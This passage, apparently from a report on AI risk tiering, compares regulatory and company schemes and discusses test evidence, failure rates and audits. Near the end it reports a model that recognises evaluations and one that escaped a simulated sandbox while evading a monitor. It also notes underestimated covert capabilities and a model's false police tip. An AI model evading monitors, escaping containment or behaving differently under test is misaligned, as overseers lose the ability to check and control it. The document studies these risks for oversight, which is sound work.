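More recent company reports cover more than what models are unable to do. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) claims that the company's models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, but acknowledges that these capabilities might be stronger than the company believes. The report makes eight claims in all, including some about the models' alignment and the safeguards around them. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) includes sections on monitoring and on deliberate underperformance in tests. Several lines of defense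 are better than one, but they may not be independent. A model with stronger covert abilities than its developer believes could also appear better aligned in tests than it is and be harder to monitor.

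## How current AI rules and company frameworks set tiers

Governments and AI companies already sort AI systems into tiers, but few of them rate severity, exposure and human control separately as the car standard does. Six schemes compare as follows:

| Scheme | Severity | Exposure | Human control | What a higher tier requires |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Through a list of sensitive uses and products | Only when officials revise the list | Can support an exemption for systems with little influence on decisions | Risk management, documentation, logging, human oversight |
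| Canada's rules for federal decisions | Yes, including reversibility | No separate rating | A small part of a discount for good safeguards | Expert review, senior approval, a human final decision |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act | Yes, within listed sectors | How often harm may occur | Not a stated criterion, but may affect the assessed impact | Risk management, explanations, human supervision |
| China's AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0 | Through the application scenario | Through the scale of use | No separate rating | Safety measures matched to the risk |
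| Japan's machine-learning guideline | Yes | Optional | Lowers the level by one or two steps | Stricter targets for data and models |
| Company frameworks | Through the model's dangerous capabilities | Mostly no | Mostly a safeguard, not a rating | Stronger security and protection against misuse |

Only the Japanese guideline gives a fixed reduction for human monitoring. The EU and Canada give credit for it less directly, and both then require human involvement in their higher tiers.

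### The EU exemption and the oversight duty

The EU AI Act places most of its demands on "high-risk" systems. A system can be high-risk because it is a regulated product, or a safety component of one, that needs an outside check before sale. It can also be high-risk because its provider intends it for a sensitive use listed in Annex III. A law firm's summary, Cuatrecasas' *Draft guidelines AI systems*, lists the eight areas Annex III covers: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes.

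According to the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026), a system's intended purpose plays an important role in its classification. Lawmakers judged how bad failures would be when they wrote the list of high-risk uses, so nobody has to rate severity for each deployment.

Article 7, which governs additions to the list, does include something close to the car standard's three ratings. It directs the Commission to consider the possible harm, how widely people use a kind of system, how autonomously it acts, whether a person can override it, and how easily someone can reverse its results. Under the article, harm to health, safety or fundamental rights never counts as easily reversible. But the Commission weighs these factors for a whole category, such as credit scoring, so a bank doesn't get a lower tier for supervising its own scoring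 system unusually well.

Article 6(3) provides a way out for individual systems. A system with a use on the list escapes the high-risk tier if it poses no significant risk of harm, including by not materially influencing decisions. It must also do at least one of the following:

- perform a narrow procedural task;
- improve the result of work that a person has already completed;
- detect patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, without replacing or influencing a completed human assessment unless a person properly reviews it;
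- prepare for an assessment that someone else will make.

A system that profiles people can't use the exemption at all.

According to Open Legal Blog Archive's *High Risk AI System Guidance Published* (2026), the draft guidelines say that human involvement does not by itself take a system out of the high-risk tier, because it cannot change the system's intended purpose. The law firm Freshfields adds that the nature and degree of human involvement may still support an argument that the system only does limited or preparatory work.

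A recruiter might use one tool to convert résumés into a common format and another to rank the applicants. The recruiter makes every final choice and could ignore either tool. The formatting tool probably qualifies for the exemption because it performs a narrow procedural task. The ranking tool does not, because it influences the choice and probably profiles the applicants. The exemption therefore depends mainly on how much the software contributes to the decision, much as the US military standard grades the software's authority rather than the operator's skill.

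This is a better basis for a lower tier than a recruiter's ability to overrule the AI, which did not protect applicants from biased advice in the Joint Research Centre's experiment.

The exemption still leaves a gap. The low classification depends on independent human judgment, but Article 14, which requires effective human oversight, applies only to high-risk systems. For example, a provider might classify an asylum-file summarizer as preparatory because a caseworker is expected to read the file and reach an independent view. Busy caseworkers may start reading only the summaries. The tool then shapes their decisions, although its stated purpose is the same, and Article 14 does not require anyone to check whether the caseworkers still read the files.

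Providers that claim the exemption must document their assessment before the system goes on the market and still register the system in an EU database, according to *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026* by the compliance company Secure Privacy. Regulators can inspect that assessment, but a document written before release is weak evidence of how caseworkers behave a year later.

A provider might also try to split one consequential decision among several agents with minor tasks. One agent could extract facts from a loan application, a second could score them and a third could draft the refusal. The law firm Arthur Cox, in *EU AI Act Commission draft guidelines high risk AI systems*, explains that the Commission would assess these agents as a single system if their combined outputs materially influence an individual decision. The car standard similarly warns analysts against dividing a common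 situation into many that each look rare.

For systems that stay in the high-risk tier, Article 14 requires oversight measures to match the system's risk, autonomy and context. Its most specific requirement covers remote biometric identification, such as matching faces on a street camera to a watchlist. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions in areas such as policing and border control.

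If each person misses 10% of false matches and their errors are independent, both will miss the same false match in 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of cases. At the "moderate" dependence used in nuclear engineering, the second person misses about 23% of the false matches that the first one missed, so both miss about 2.3%. The word "separately" therefore matters, because two officers who discuss the same photograph may catch few more false matches than one officer alone.

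The EU AI Act's high-risk duties do not apply yet. A package of amendments, the AI Omnibus, postponed them from August 2026 to December 2, 2027 for standalone systems and August 2, 2028 for systems built into products, according to Addleshaw Goddard's *EU AI Act draft Commission guidelines classification high risk AI systems*. The Commission's draft guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means. *Issue 6 draft high-risk guidelines*, from the newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded, gave the end of 2026 as the target for a final version.

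### Reversibility and human decisions in Canada

Canada's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* covers administrative decisions by federal departments, such as whether someone qualifies for a benefit. Departments complete a questionnaire called the Algorithmic Impact Assessment, and the score places the system at one of four levels:

| Level | Typical effects of a decision | Who may decide |
|---|---|---|
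| I | Little or no impact; reversible and brief | The system alone |
| II | Moderate; probably reversible and short-term | The system alone |
| III | High; difficult to reverse and ongoing | A person must make the final decision |
| IV | Very high; irreversible and perpetual | A person must make the final decision |

Higher levels also bring more outside review, and level IV systems need approval from the Treasury Board, a cabinet committee.

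In the table, human involvement is a requirement at high levels rather than a reason to assign a low one. This avoids much of the trouble with giving credit for controllability, because a department cannot get a system rated level I by promising that staff will check the results.

The questionnaire does give some credit for safeguards, though. It scores impact and mitigation separately. If a department earns at least 80% of the available mitigation points, the tool deducts 15% from the impact score. The mitigation questions cover matters such as consultation, data quality, appeals and whether staff can override the system. A system that scores 55% of the maximum for impact would be at level III, which starts just above 50%, but the deduction would move it to level II.

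The override option could therefore help a system qualify for a level at which nobody has to make the final decision. This is circular, but the effect is small because the override questions carry only a few of the mitigation points, and the deduction changes the level only of systems already close to a boundary.

A more serious weakness is that requiring a human to make the final decision may not provide much protection, because an official who approves every recommendation satisfies the rule as well as one who studies each case. An official may also rate a wrong refusal as fully reversible in a risk assessment, even though it could last for years if the applicant doesn't know that a mistake occurred.

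### Significance in South Korea and scale in China

South Korea's AI Basic Act, which took effect on January 22, 2026, places extra duties on "high-impact" AI. *AI Basic Act Guideline Commentary Series (3)* (2025), by the law firm Bae, Kim & Lee, explains the two-step test for this category. The system must operate in a listed area and be likely to have a significant impact on, or pose a risk to, human life, physical safety or fundamental rights. Assessors consider the system's purpose, functions and context of use, how essential the threatened rights are, and how much the system raises the risk.

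Neither step makes human intervention a separate criterion, but a lawyer's checklist, *How to Screen for High-Impact AI in Korea*, shows where it could still matter. The checklist covers ten sectors, including health care, transport, hiring and credit, and public services. Several of its screening questions concern systems that only "influence" or "support" a decision, so an official's final signature would not end the screening at the first step. Companies then record how severe, likely and reversible the harm would be, and how people use the output in a real decision.

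A company could argue at this second step that a human decision-maker makes the impact less significant. This argument is plausible if a loan officer considers the tool's output along with many other things, but much weaker if the officer sees only a score and a recommended answer. The Ministry of Science and ICT revised its guidelines on January 29, 2026, after the law took effect, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Ministry of Science and ICT released revised high-impact AI decision guidelines*. Companies that are still unsure can ask the ministry to confirm a system's status.

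Operators of high-impact AI systems in South Korea must provide a mechanism for human intervention and supervision, according to Cooley's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026). They must also explain the system's results as far as they can, protect users and document their safety work. If an operator successfully argued that its system is not high-impact because human oversight makes it less dangerous, the specific duty to provide that oversight would no longer apply, as in the EU.

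Enforcement has been light so far. The US International Trade Administration reports a grace period of at least one year in 2026, during which the ministry will generally postpone investigations and fines except in cases of serious social harm, such as deaths or human-rights violations.

China's AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0 gives more weight to how many people or systems a failure could reach. It has five risk levels, assigned by application scenario, level of intelligence and scale of application, according to *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* from SESEC, a European project that monitors Chinese standards.

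The scenario roughly corresponds to severity, and the scale to exposure. Counting scale directly avoids the fleet-size problem in ISO 26262. The level of intelligence is harder to match to a single factor, because a more capable system can do more damage and may leave people less time to respond, but may also make fewer mistakes. A single rating for intelligence doesn't distinguish these effects, and none of the three criteria measures whether anyone could stop the system.

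China's national cybersecurity emergency center developed the framework with research institutes and companies and released it in September 2025 (Jiang, 2025, *New AI safety governance framework unveiled*). It is not a law. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* describes it as a technical document that is still "exploring risk grading methods", so companies should probably not treat the criteria as final.

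### Japan's discount for human monitoring

Japan has the AI scheme closest to the car standard. It is a voluntary guideline from the National Institute of Advanced Industrial Science and Technology (AIST), a public research body, and it applies to the machine-learning component within a larger system. The second edition was published in English as *Machine Learning Quality Management Guideline* (2022). The fourth and latest edition, *機械学習品質マネジメントガイドライン* (2023), is in Japanese.

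The guideline has seven AI Safety Levels (AISL 0, 0.1, 0.2, 1, 2, 3 and 4). The top four correspond roughly to the four Safety Integrity Levels of IEC 61508. AIST added the lower three because many IT services can cause only minor damage, and IEC 61508 would group them all below its lowest level.

Assessors find the level in one table for injuries and another for economic losses. The economic table is the simpler one:

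| Possible loss | Nobody can avoid it | People can avoid it by monitoring | A person must always check or operate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threatens the survival of the business | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Serious damage to operations | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Considerable, specific damage | 2 | 1 | 0.2 |
| Minor loss of profit | 1 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| No expected damage | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |

In the first four rows, human monitoring lowers the level by one step, and a compulsory human check lowers it by two. The injury table allows similar reductions for less serious harm. For deaths, it sets no reduction of its own, and the assessor must first apply IEC 61508 or an equivalent standard. There is no column for exposure, but the fourth edition allows assessors to consider the frequency of harm when a relevant safety standard does.

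The discount can determine whether AIST advises a developer to redesign the whole system, which it does when a machine-learning component is at AISL 3 or 4 because it sets no measures for those levels. An AI agent that could seriously damage a company's operations would be at AISL 3 if nobody could intervene. If a person had to approve every action, the same agent would be at AISL 1, the lowest of the levels that correspond to IEC 61508.

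Neither table sets a success rate for the person. The rate needed to justify the discount follows from the spacing of the IEC 61508 levels, where each step down permits about ten times as many failures:

- One step down permits 10 times as many failures, so people must stop 90% of them to keep the harm the same.
- Two steps down permit 100 times as many, so people must stop 99%.

These figures match ISO 26262's lower limits for C2 and C1. Anthropic's testers refused only 13.6% of dangerous commands. If an agent's failures rose a hundredfold and its reviewers refused the same share, the harm would be 86 times as great (100 × 0.864).

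This calculation simplifies by treating the AISL levels as measured failure rates, and AIST did not design the table around coding agents. Still, it shows that the table lowers the required level most for the arrangement in which fatigue is most likely. A compulsory check guarantees that someone has an opportunity to intervene, but the lower level is justified only if that person usually uses the opportunity well.

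AIST rates fairness separately, on three levels. A component is at the highest level if, for example, it handles personal data and its output directly affects people's rights. This part of the scheme does not lower the level for human monitoring. That fits the evidence that overseers often fail to notice discrimination, although AIST does not give this as the reason. If human monitoring lowered a hiring tool's safety level, its fairness requirements would therefore stay the same.

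#### When the monitoring changes

The AIST guideline's most useful rule for AI agents applies when a company supervises a new system closely at first and less closely later. The company may set different quality goals for the two periods, but it must change the goals at the same time as the supervision.

One of the guideline's diagrams shows a trial with people present, at a low required quality level, followed by full unmanned operation at a high one. The project has to pass a gate between the two, so a successful supervised trial doesn't count as approval to remove the supervisors. The developer uses what it learned in the trial for the next round of development, which includes a new risk analysis and quality tests.

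Suppose a company tests a refund agent for three months while an employee approves every payment. The employee rejects 40 bad refunds, and no customer complains. The lack of complaints doesn't show that the agent is ready to work alone, because it reflects the agent and the employee together. The relevant figure for the unsupervised agent is the 40 bad refunds it would have paid.

Many AI agents have no such gate. A programmer can turn off Claude Code's permission requests in a few seconds, which moves the work from the "always check" column towards one of the others. Under AIST's rule, the required quality would rise at the same moment.

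The guideline is a limited model for agents. It mainly covers supervised learning, in which developers train a system on examples with correct answers. The fourth edition adds material on using foundation models but excludes problems for which the developer cannot specify a correct answer. Planning an open-ended project may be such a problem, so a company could borrow the levels and the timing rule for agents more easily than the detailed requirements.

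### Tiers based on what a model can do

Large AI developers have mostly based tiers on a model's capabilities instead. Anthropic introduced its AI Safety Levels in 2023, taking the idea from the biosafety levels that laboratories use for dangerous organisms. Despite the name, they are unrelated to AIST's levels. In May 2025 the company applied the third level to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model would substantially help people with basic technical training make weapons of mass destruction. The level brought tighter protection against theft of the model and more safeguards against misuse for such weapons.

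The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two thresholds. A model reaches "High" if it could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and "Critical" if it could open unprecedented ones. Severe harm means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI requires safeguards before it deploys a High model, and also during development for a Critical one.

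Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* uses "critical capability levels". One applies when a model has enough situational awareness and stealth that, without further safeguards, the company could not rule out the model significantly undermining human control.

All three approaches roughly estimate the most severe harm a model could make possible. Like ISO 26262, they set the tier before counting the developer's own safeguards. They generally do not account for how many copies will run, what permissions each copy will have or who will monitor them.

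Those omissions matter for ordinary deployments. Anthropic released Claude Haiku 4.5 under its second safety level because the model was less capable in the relevant areas than the company's larger ones. The same model later sent the false tip to the Philadelphia police, which required web access but no dangerous capability. A rating of the deployment would have had to account for that access and for the fact that no one reviewed submissions. The model's capability level did not account for either, though Anthropic might have made the same mistake even with a deployment rating.

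Developers still have good reasons to start with capabilities. A company that releases a general-purpose model can't list its uses in advance, let alone rate them. But the model's capabilities limit the harm any user could do with it, so the company can prepare for the worst case without predicting who will use it. Some safeguards also work only at the level of the model. Thieves who copy its weights (the numbers that determine its behavior) can run it without the original deployer's permission limits or supervisors.

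Deliberate misuse strengthens the argument. Controllability in the car standard relies on a driver who wants to avoid a crash. Someone who asks a model for help with a weapon wants the harm to happen, so that person's ability to stop the model provides no protection. The appropriate rating is C3 unless somebody else is watching and can intervene.

The case for capability tiers is weaker for accidents and for harm below the companies' thresholds. A model below every threshold could still run payroll for a large employer or answer calls at a clinic, and its capability tier doesn't help the deployer decide how much evidence either use needs. The tier also depends on tests that may underestimate what the model can do with tools, which was one of the reviewers' objections to DeepMind's scheming safety case.

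Human control does enter OpenAI's framework earlier, when the company decides which types of risk to track. A risk must meet five conditions, one of which is that the harm would be immediate or that no feasible measures could remedy it. This condition resembles a controllability judgment about a whole category of harm, but it doesn't address whether anyone will actually remedy the harm. If an agent slowly corrupted a pension fund's records, experts might be able to repair the damage, but no one might have the job of looking for it.

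Company frameworks take some account of deployment. In September 2025, Google DeepMind extended its safety reviews to large-scale internal use of models that reach certain capability levels in AI research. The scale of use can therefore trigger a review, but only if the model has reached those levels.

Developers and deployers use tiers for different decisions. A developer has to decide whether it can safely release and protect a model, and capability is a sensible starting point for that. A hospital deciding what one copy of the model may do still has to rate its own use, and it shouldn't treat a low capability tier as evidence that the use is low-stakes.

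### A scale of autonomy for agents

Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, grade something that capability thresholds leave out: the role that remains for the user. They describe five levels:

| Level | User's role | How the work proceeds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The user directs the work, and the agent helps on request |
| 2 | Collaborator | The user and agent plan and work together, and the user can take over |
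| 3 | Consultant | The agent leads but asks the user for advice and preferences |
| 4 | Approver | The agent involves the user only when it is stuck or needs approval |
| 5 | Observer | The agent works alone, and the user can watch or stop it |

The paper treats autonomy as a design choice separate from capability. A company can run a very capable model at level 1, where it acts only on request, or give a much weaker one the freedom of level 5. This makes the scale a useful addition to a capability rating, especially for a deployer who cannot change the model but can change how independently it works.

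The levels describe a user's opportunities to intervene, not how often intervention succeeds, so they do not measure controllability. Anthropic's testers were approvers and caught few of the dangerous commands, but an observer with a good alarm and plenty of time might do better. The scale also leaves out severity and exposure, so a Level 5 agent that sorts old photographs may be harmless.

The level numbers also don't match those for cars. A Level 4 car needs nothing from its passengers within its permitted conditions, but a level 4 agent still relies on an approver. A company that treated the two alike because the numbers match would get the human's role wrong.

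Feng and colleagues also propose "autonomy certificates", in which an outside body would state the highest level of autonomy at which an agent may operate, given its capabilities and surroundings. A fixed maximum would be useful because users often change an agent's autonomy during a task. Someone may discuss a plan with Claude Code, approve a few commands and then leave it running for 45 minutes. An average level for that session would hide the period when the user was least able to step in.

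## What evidence each tier should demand

A tier affects safety only through the work it requires. In ISO 26262, tables set much of that work by marking each method as highly recommended, recommended, or neither at each ASIL. A developer who leaves out a highly recommended method has to justify the alternative. One table from the 2011 edition, reproduced by Salay and colleagues, includes graceful degradation, in which a faulty system drops its less important functions and keeps the rest running. This method is recommended at ASIL A and B and highly recommended at C and D.

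Test coverage, the independence of assessors and the hardware targets also become stricter. These are the main steps in the 2018 edition:

| Requirement | ASIL A | ASIL B | ASIL C | ASIL D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highly recommended coverage in unit tests | Statements | Statements and branches | Branches | Branches, and each condition separately |
| Who does the functional safety assessment | No assessment required | Another person, if the company does one | Someone outside the team | Someone outside the department |
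| Limit on dangerous hardware failures per billion hours | None | 100 (recommended) | 100 | 10 |
| Share of hardware faults that must not defeat the safety goal alone | None | 90% (recommended) | 97% | 99% |

Coverage measures how much of the code the tests exercise. Suppose a program pays a refund if an item has arrived and a manager has approved. One test in which both conditions are true runs every statement. Covering both branches takes a second test, in which the program does not pay. Covering each condition separately takes three tests in total, because the tester must show that either condition can block the payment by itself.

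These measures reveal little about a neural network. Its decisions depend on numerical weights rather than branches in the code, and a single input typically runs almost all of that code. One test can therefore score close to 100% while leaving nearly all of the network's behavior untested.

### Decomposition and similar AI models

A developer who splits a requirement between two independent elements must give them grades that add up to the original, counting QM as 0, A as 1, B as 2, C as 3 and D as 4. An ASIL D requirement can therefore become C + A, B + B or D + QM. No single cause may disable both elements, and the hardware failure targets stay at the original grade.

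A shared weakness can make two AI models checking the same action a weaker B + B pair than they appear. Suppose each misses one dangerous command in 1,000. If their errors are independent, both miss the same command once in a million. If a tenth of each model's misses come from a weakness they share, both miss about one in 10,000, which is a hundred times as many, and the second model reduces the misses only tenfold.

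Models are likely to share weaknesses because developers train many of them on much of the same text with similar methods. Bloomfield and Rushby have little doubt that diverse components make a system more reliable, but they warn that engineers cannot assume the components fail independently and will struggle to quantify the benefit. Salay and colleagues suggested running several pedestrian detectors with different models and training data and treating disagreement as a sign of failure, but this misses errors that all the detectors share.

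A company could measure the dependence directly by checking how often the second model catches dangerous commands that the first one missed. To show with 95% confidence that it catches at least 90% of them, the company needs a sample of 29 missed commands, and the second model must catch them all. If the first model misses one dangerous command in 1,000, finding 29 misses takes about 29,000 dangerous commands. Without such a test, using two similar models should not justify a lower grade.

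D + QM is often a better pattern for AI. The developer assigns the full safety requirement for a hazard to a guard, a simple program that blocks unsafe actions, and leaves the model at ordinary quality for that hazard. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend guards where checking a result is easier than producing it. For example, a few lines of conventional code can cap an agent's refunds at $500 a minute, and engineers can test those lines with the car standard's existing methods. The guard must run where the agent cannot change it. It also cannot detect undeserved refunds, so the model still needs evidence for that hazard.

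### Which requirements survive machine learning

In 2017, Salay and colleagues reviewed the 75 software techniques in ISO 26262. Of the 34 that apply to individual units of code, about 40% did not apply to machine learning at all. For example, a trained network has no equivalent of the rule against using one variable name for several purposes. Some of the others carried over unchanged, such as testing inputs at the edge of the permitted range, and some needed adapting, such as having colleagues walk through the code. Most of the highly recommended techniques that carried over were for the lower ASILs, so the standard offered less help with the most safety-critical software.

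Salay and colleagues proposed writing each requirement around its purpose. For example, the rule about variable names exists to make code clear enough for people to spot bugs, so a standard could instead require any accepted method of making a component clearer.

Specification is a harder problem because the standard assumes that engineers can fully describe what each component should do and check it against that description. Nobody can write a complete definition of what a pedestrian looks like, and a set of training examples is always incomplete. Salay and colleagues therefore wanted partial specifications where possible, such as a rule that pedestrians are less than nine feet tall, which can filter out some false detections. They also advised against letting one trained model do the whole job from sensor to steering. Many current AI agents come close to that design, since one model interprets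 the request, plans the work and chooses each action.

ISO/IEC TR 5469, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), acknowledged that mature functional safety standards did not cover AI and that some prohibited it. The technical report sorts AI technology into three classes. Class I can meet existing standards. Class II cannot fully meet them, but developers can identify other ways to give it the necessary safety properties. For Class III, nobody has yet identified adequate methods. An agent that follows open-ended instructions probably belongs in Class III, at least until its owner narrows the task.

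TR 5469 also warns about systems that keep learning after deployment, because their behavior gradually moves away from what engineers tested. An agent with a growing memory may have the same problem even if its weights never change.

ISO/IEC is turning the report into a technical specification, TS 22440, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*. Part 1 will contain the requirements. Part 3 gives examples, and the comment period on a draft of it closed in April 2026. According to the British standards body BSI, the series covers AI inside safety functions, conventional protections around AI, and AI that helps engineers design safety functions.

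For cars, ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), known as PAS 8800, extends ISO 26262 and ISO 21448. ISO explains in the introduction that it cannot give detailed requirements because uses of AI vary widely and the technology changes quickly. Each project therefore has to build its own assurance argument, with evidence about matters such as training data, testing and monitoring in service. The older standards still cover hazard analysis, so an AI function's ASIL continues to depend on severity, exposure and controllability.

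This is a sensible response to a fast-moving field, but it makes the tier less informative. Two manufacturers could both claim ASIL D for a pedestrian detector with quite different evidence, and the assessor would have to judge whether each had done enough.

Several older requirements still apply to an AI agent with little change. Its owner can analyze hazards, test behavior from the outside, inject faults and appoint independent reviewers. Bloomfield and Rushby add that nobody can trust a system without knowing exactly which version the evidence describes. For an agent, that means recording the model, instructions, tools and permissions, since changing any of them could invalidate the tests.

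### Failure targets and the rule of three

IEC 61508 attaches a range of tolerable failure rates to each Safety Integrity Level. A function that rarely has to act, such as an emergency shutdown, has a limit per demand. A function that acts often or continuously has a limit per hour. The table shows how much failure-free testing it takes to support the upper limit of each range at 95% confidence:

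| Level | Failures per demand | Clean trials | Dangerous failures per hour | Clean hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 30 | 1 in a million to 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 300 | 1 in 10 million to 1 in a million | 3 million |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 million | 30 million |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 1 in a billion to 1 in 100 million | 300 million |

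The amounts of testing come from the "rule of three", a shortcut for the calculation behind the driver trials. If *n* independent trials produce no failures, they support a failure rate below about 3/*n* at 95% confidence, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. Supporting a claim of fewer than 1 failure in 1,000 takes about 3,000 trials with no failures, or about 4,700 with one.

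For physical systems, the hours become impractical, since 300 million hours is about 34,000 years for a single machine. Software agents can run thousands of trials in parallel, so a company may be able to finish 3,000 in a day. But large deployments need lower failure rates. The 100,000 refund agents in the earlier example take 20 million actions a day, so a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 would mean 20,000 mistakes daily. Supporting a claim of fewer than one mistake a day would take 60 million trials without a mistake.

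### When clean tests prove less

The rule of three assumes that the trials are independent, resemble real use, and reveal every failure. AI tests can fall short on all of these points:

- **Repetition.** If a company makes 3,000 tests by rewording 30 tasks, the results may be worth little more than 30 trials, which support a rate of only 1 in 10.
- **Missing situations.** Suppose 1% of real requests are of a kind that the tests omit, and the agent fails on 20% of them. Its failure rate is then at least 1 in 500, even if it passed 3,000 tests and never fails on anything else.
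- **Weak grading.** If the grader notices only half of the failures, 3,000 apparently clean trials support 1 in 500 instead of 1 in 1,000.

A model may also recognize that it is being tested. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2. 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (December 2026), a Chinese technology news report on the findings, stated that in 96% of test episodes the model considered whether it was being evaluated.

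Suppose, pessimistically, that a model always behaves well when it suspects a test and never suspects one in real use. If it suspected a test in 2,880 of 3,000 clean trials, only the other 120 would be evidence about its ordinary behavior. They would support an upper bound on its failure rate of only 3/120, or 1 in 40. If it kept suspecting tests equally often, getting 3,000 informative trials would take 75,000 in total.

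The true loss may be much smaller. A model can show signs of test awareness without changing its behavior, or show them just as often in real use. How much this awareness changes behavior matters most, and there is little public evidence on that. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a LessWrong forum post, discusses Anthropic's own analysis of Mythos 5.2. In 43% of audit transcripts, a judge model linked internal signs of test awareness to a concrete choice Mythos made, compared with 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. cheema objects that Anthropic offers little or no estimate of whether this awareness makes behavior better or worse, or by how much.

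Companies can reduce the problem by testing on real work. In a shadow trial, an agent receives live tasks and proposes actions, but the existing staff or software carry out the work. But the agent never sees the results of its own actions, so a shadow trial may miss failures that develop over many steps.

Monitors also need testing. In another AISI experiment, Mythos 5.2, with its safeguards switched off, tried to escape a weakly protected simulated sandbox while a monitor watched its actions but not its written reasoning. According to 凤凰网科技, 45% of the attempts it carried out succeeded without an alert, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. The model refused to try in 64% of episodes, so undetected escapes occurred in about 16% of all episodes. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) concludes that several of the properties that make AI systems monitorable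 are weakening. A monitor's catch rate on last year's model is therefore poor evidence of how well it will catch this year's model.

### Whether higher levels buy more safety

Critics have complained for decades that higher integrity levels require more process without proof that it makes systems safer. IEC 61508 prescribes software development methods and a target failure rate for each level, but there is little evidence that the methods achieve that rate, and they may mostly produce paperwork.

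Direct comparisons between levels are rare. The best-known one concerns the C-130J, a military transport aircraft. British analysts examined its software around 2000 and reported no discernible difference in remaining defects between code developed to aviation's level A and code developed to level B. This casts doubt on the idea that each level brings a large gain, but the analysis covered only one aircraft and counted defects, not accidents. Levels A and B also differ mainly in how thoroughly developers test conditions in the code, so level A could still be better than level D.

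Accident records cannot easily settle the matter either. Failures at the highest levels should be so rare that a comparison would need many millions of operating hours. Developers also use those levels for the most dangerous functions, so a higher accident rate might reflect the danger of the function rather than a weakness in the method.

Defenders point out that no modern aviation accident has resulted from a failure to verify software. Bloomfield and Rushby note that the industry achieved this with fairly elementary methods, mainly code reviews, automated code analysis and testing, applied slowly and at great expense. The record is impressive evidence for aviation's safety system as a whole, but it does not isolate the benefit of a higher assurance level, because cautious design and trained crews also contribute. An extra dollar may do more good if spent checking that the safety requirements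 cover the hazards, since Bloomfield and Rushby trace modern aircraft failures to that step.

Safety cases face a similar objection. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) advocates them for AI but acknowledges that industries have adopted them because they seem reasonable, without conclusive evidence that they work. It also describes how safety cases can become a bureaucratic exercise, a problem that an official review highlighted after the loss of a British Nimrod military aircraft in 2006.

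*Clear, Compelling Arguments* makes a better case for evidence about process. Aircraft are safe because engineers made careful decisions throughout development, not because test planes didn't crash. Evidence about such decisions matters most where testing is weakest, as with rare failures and models that recognize when they are being tested. AI developers often present only test results from just before release, omitting evidence that could partly make up for those tests' weaknesses.

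Integrity levels are therefore a defensible way to direct limited effort, but assigning a system a level does not prove its failure rate. AI companies could collect the comparative data that other industries lack by planting faults in copies of an agent, putting the copies through two tiers of assurance, and counting the faults found at each tier. They could then drop the requirements that uncover no faults.

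### How confident to be

According to Bloomfield and Rushby, a safety case has to support judgments about both how safe a system is and how confident people can be in that assessment. Both requirements are orders of magnitude stricter for critical systems than for everyday ones. They argue that developers cannot reach the higher level by putting more effort into ordinary methods. In their view, testing a model only from the outside, even with experts trying to make it misbehave, gives very low confidence.

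Confidence in a claimed failure rate has to rise with the tier, because even a small chance that the claim is false can account for most of the risk. Suppose a company is 95% confident that its agent fails in no more than 1 in 1,000 tasks, but the agent would fail in 1 in 10 if that claim were false. The overall chance of failure is then up to 0.95 × 0.001 + 0.05 × 0.1 ≈ 0.6%, six times the claimed limit, and most of it comes from the 5% chance that the claim is false. With 99.9% confidence, the figure falls to 0.11%.

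High confidence in a safety case is hard to reach because the argument has many parts. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) examines a fragment of an argument that a model could not help people carry out cyberattacks. To be 95% confident in the whole fragment, an assessor would need 99.3% confidence in each of its seven parts. This calculation assumes that the parts are independent and all necessary, so separate lines of argument for the same claim could improve the result. The probabilities also rest on judgment, which limits their value for deciding whether a case has passed.

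Bloomfield and Rushby distinguish a measured claim from a useful one. "The agent passed 3,000 tests" is a measured claim, while "The agent will fail in fewer than 1 in 1,000 real tasks" is a useful one. To infer the second from the first, the company also needs to argue that the tests resemble real use. A sentence or two may be enough at a low tier, but at a high tier the company should list the reasons the inference might fail and answer each one.

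### Audit assurance levels

Deployers rarely have access to the evidence inside an AI company. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, proposed four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) in January 2026 to show how far outsiders can rely on an audit of such a company:

| Level | Typical audit | What it can miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks of outside testing and some internal documents | Any deliberate concealment; gaps between documents and practice | $300,000 to $600,000 |
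| AAL-2, moderate | Months of work, including repeating some company tests and interviewing staff | Problems outside the samples; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3, high | Several years of monitoring with full access to models and records | Extremely sophisticated deception; tampered hardware | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous checks, including of hardware, designed to expose active deception | Entirely new ways to evade the checks | Several million dollars a year |

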